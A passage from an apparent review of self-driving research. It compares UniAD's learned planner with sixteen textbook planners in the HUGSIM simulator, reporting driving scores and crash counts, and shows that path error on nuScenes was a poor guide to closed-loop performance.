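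All of these figures are averages over ordinary driving, and no car carried out any of the plans. The learned costs also transferred poorly. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.86 at separating safe from unsafe samples on nuScenes but only 0.63 on the German recordings.

A more radical change is to remove the learned planner. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) kept UniAD's trained perception unchanged and replaced only its planner, which had learned from human driving. It tested sixteen replacements, each combining a textbook method for finding a path with another for setting the speed and adjusting the path. All of them used UniAD's detections and forecasts to avoid other cars. The tests ran in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that renders camera images from real drives and inserts extra cars.

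Nine of the sixteen planners scored higher than UniAD's planner and seven scored lower. The best raised the driving score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100, a gain of 9.7 ± 1.4 points when averaged over scenarios. It used a search limited to paths a car can steer, followed by numerical optimisation. Picking the best of sixteen slightly overstates its gain, but the runner-up, which used a different search and the same optimisation, gained 9.0 points. Look tuned the planners on nuScenes and did not change them for HUGSIM.

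The inserted cars test planners in scenes where continuing as before is wrong. The score rose by 18.8 points when a stationary car was in the way, by 17.8 with an oncoming car and by 15.1 with a crossing car, but it did not rise when a car steered straight at the test car. UniAD's planner hit the stationary car in 31 of 80 scenarios, while the best textbook planner hit it in 13.

UniAD hit a car in 182 runs. The best textbook planner, using the same perception, finished the route in 31 of them, so some of UniAD's crashes must come from its planner. The other 151 runs don't show whether the planner or the perception was at fault, because textbook planners have faults of their own. Most of the sixteen textbook planners drove more slowly than UniAD's planner and covered less of the route. A learned model, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 points on the same scenarios, more than any of the sixteen, so the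 study isn't evidence against learned planners in general.

Choosing by path error would have led to the wrong planner here too. The combination with the lowest error on nuScenes, 0.735 m, scored 34.9 in HUGSIM, seven points below the top-scoring one, whose error was 0.871 m. The combination with the highest error, 1.528 m, scored 33.9, slightly above UniAD's planner, whose error was 0.947 m.
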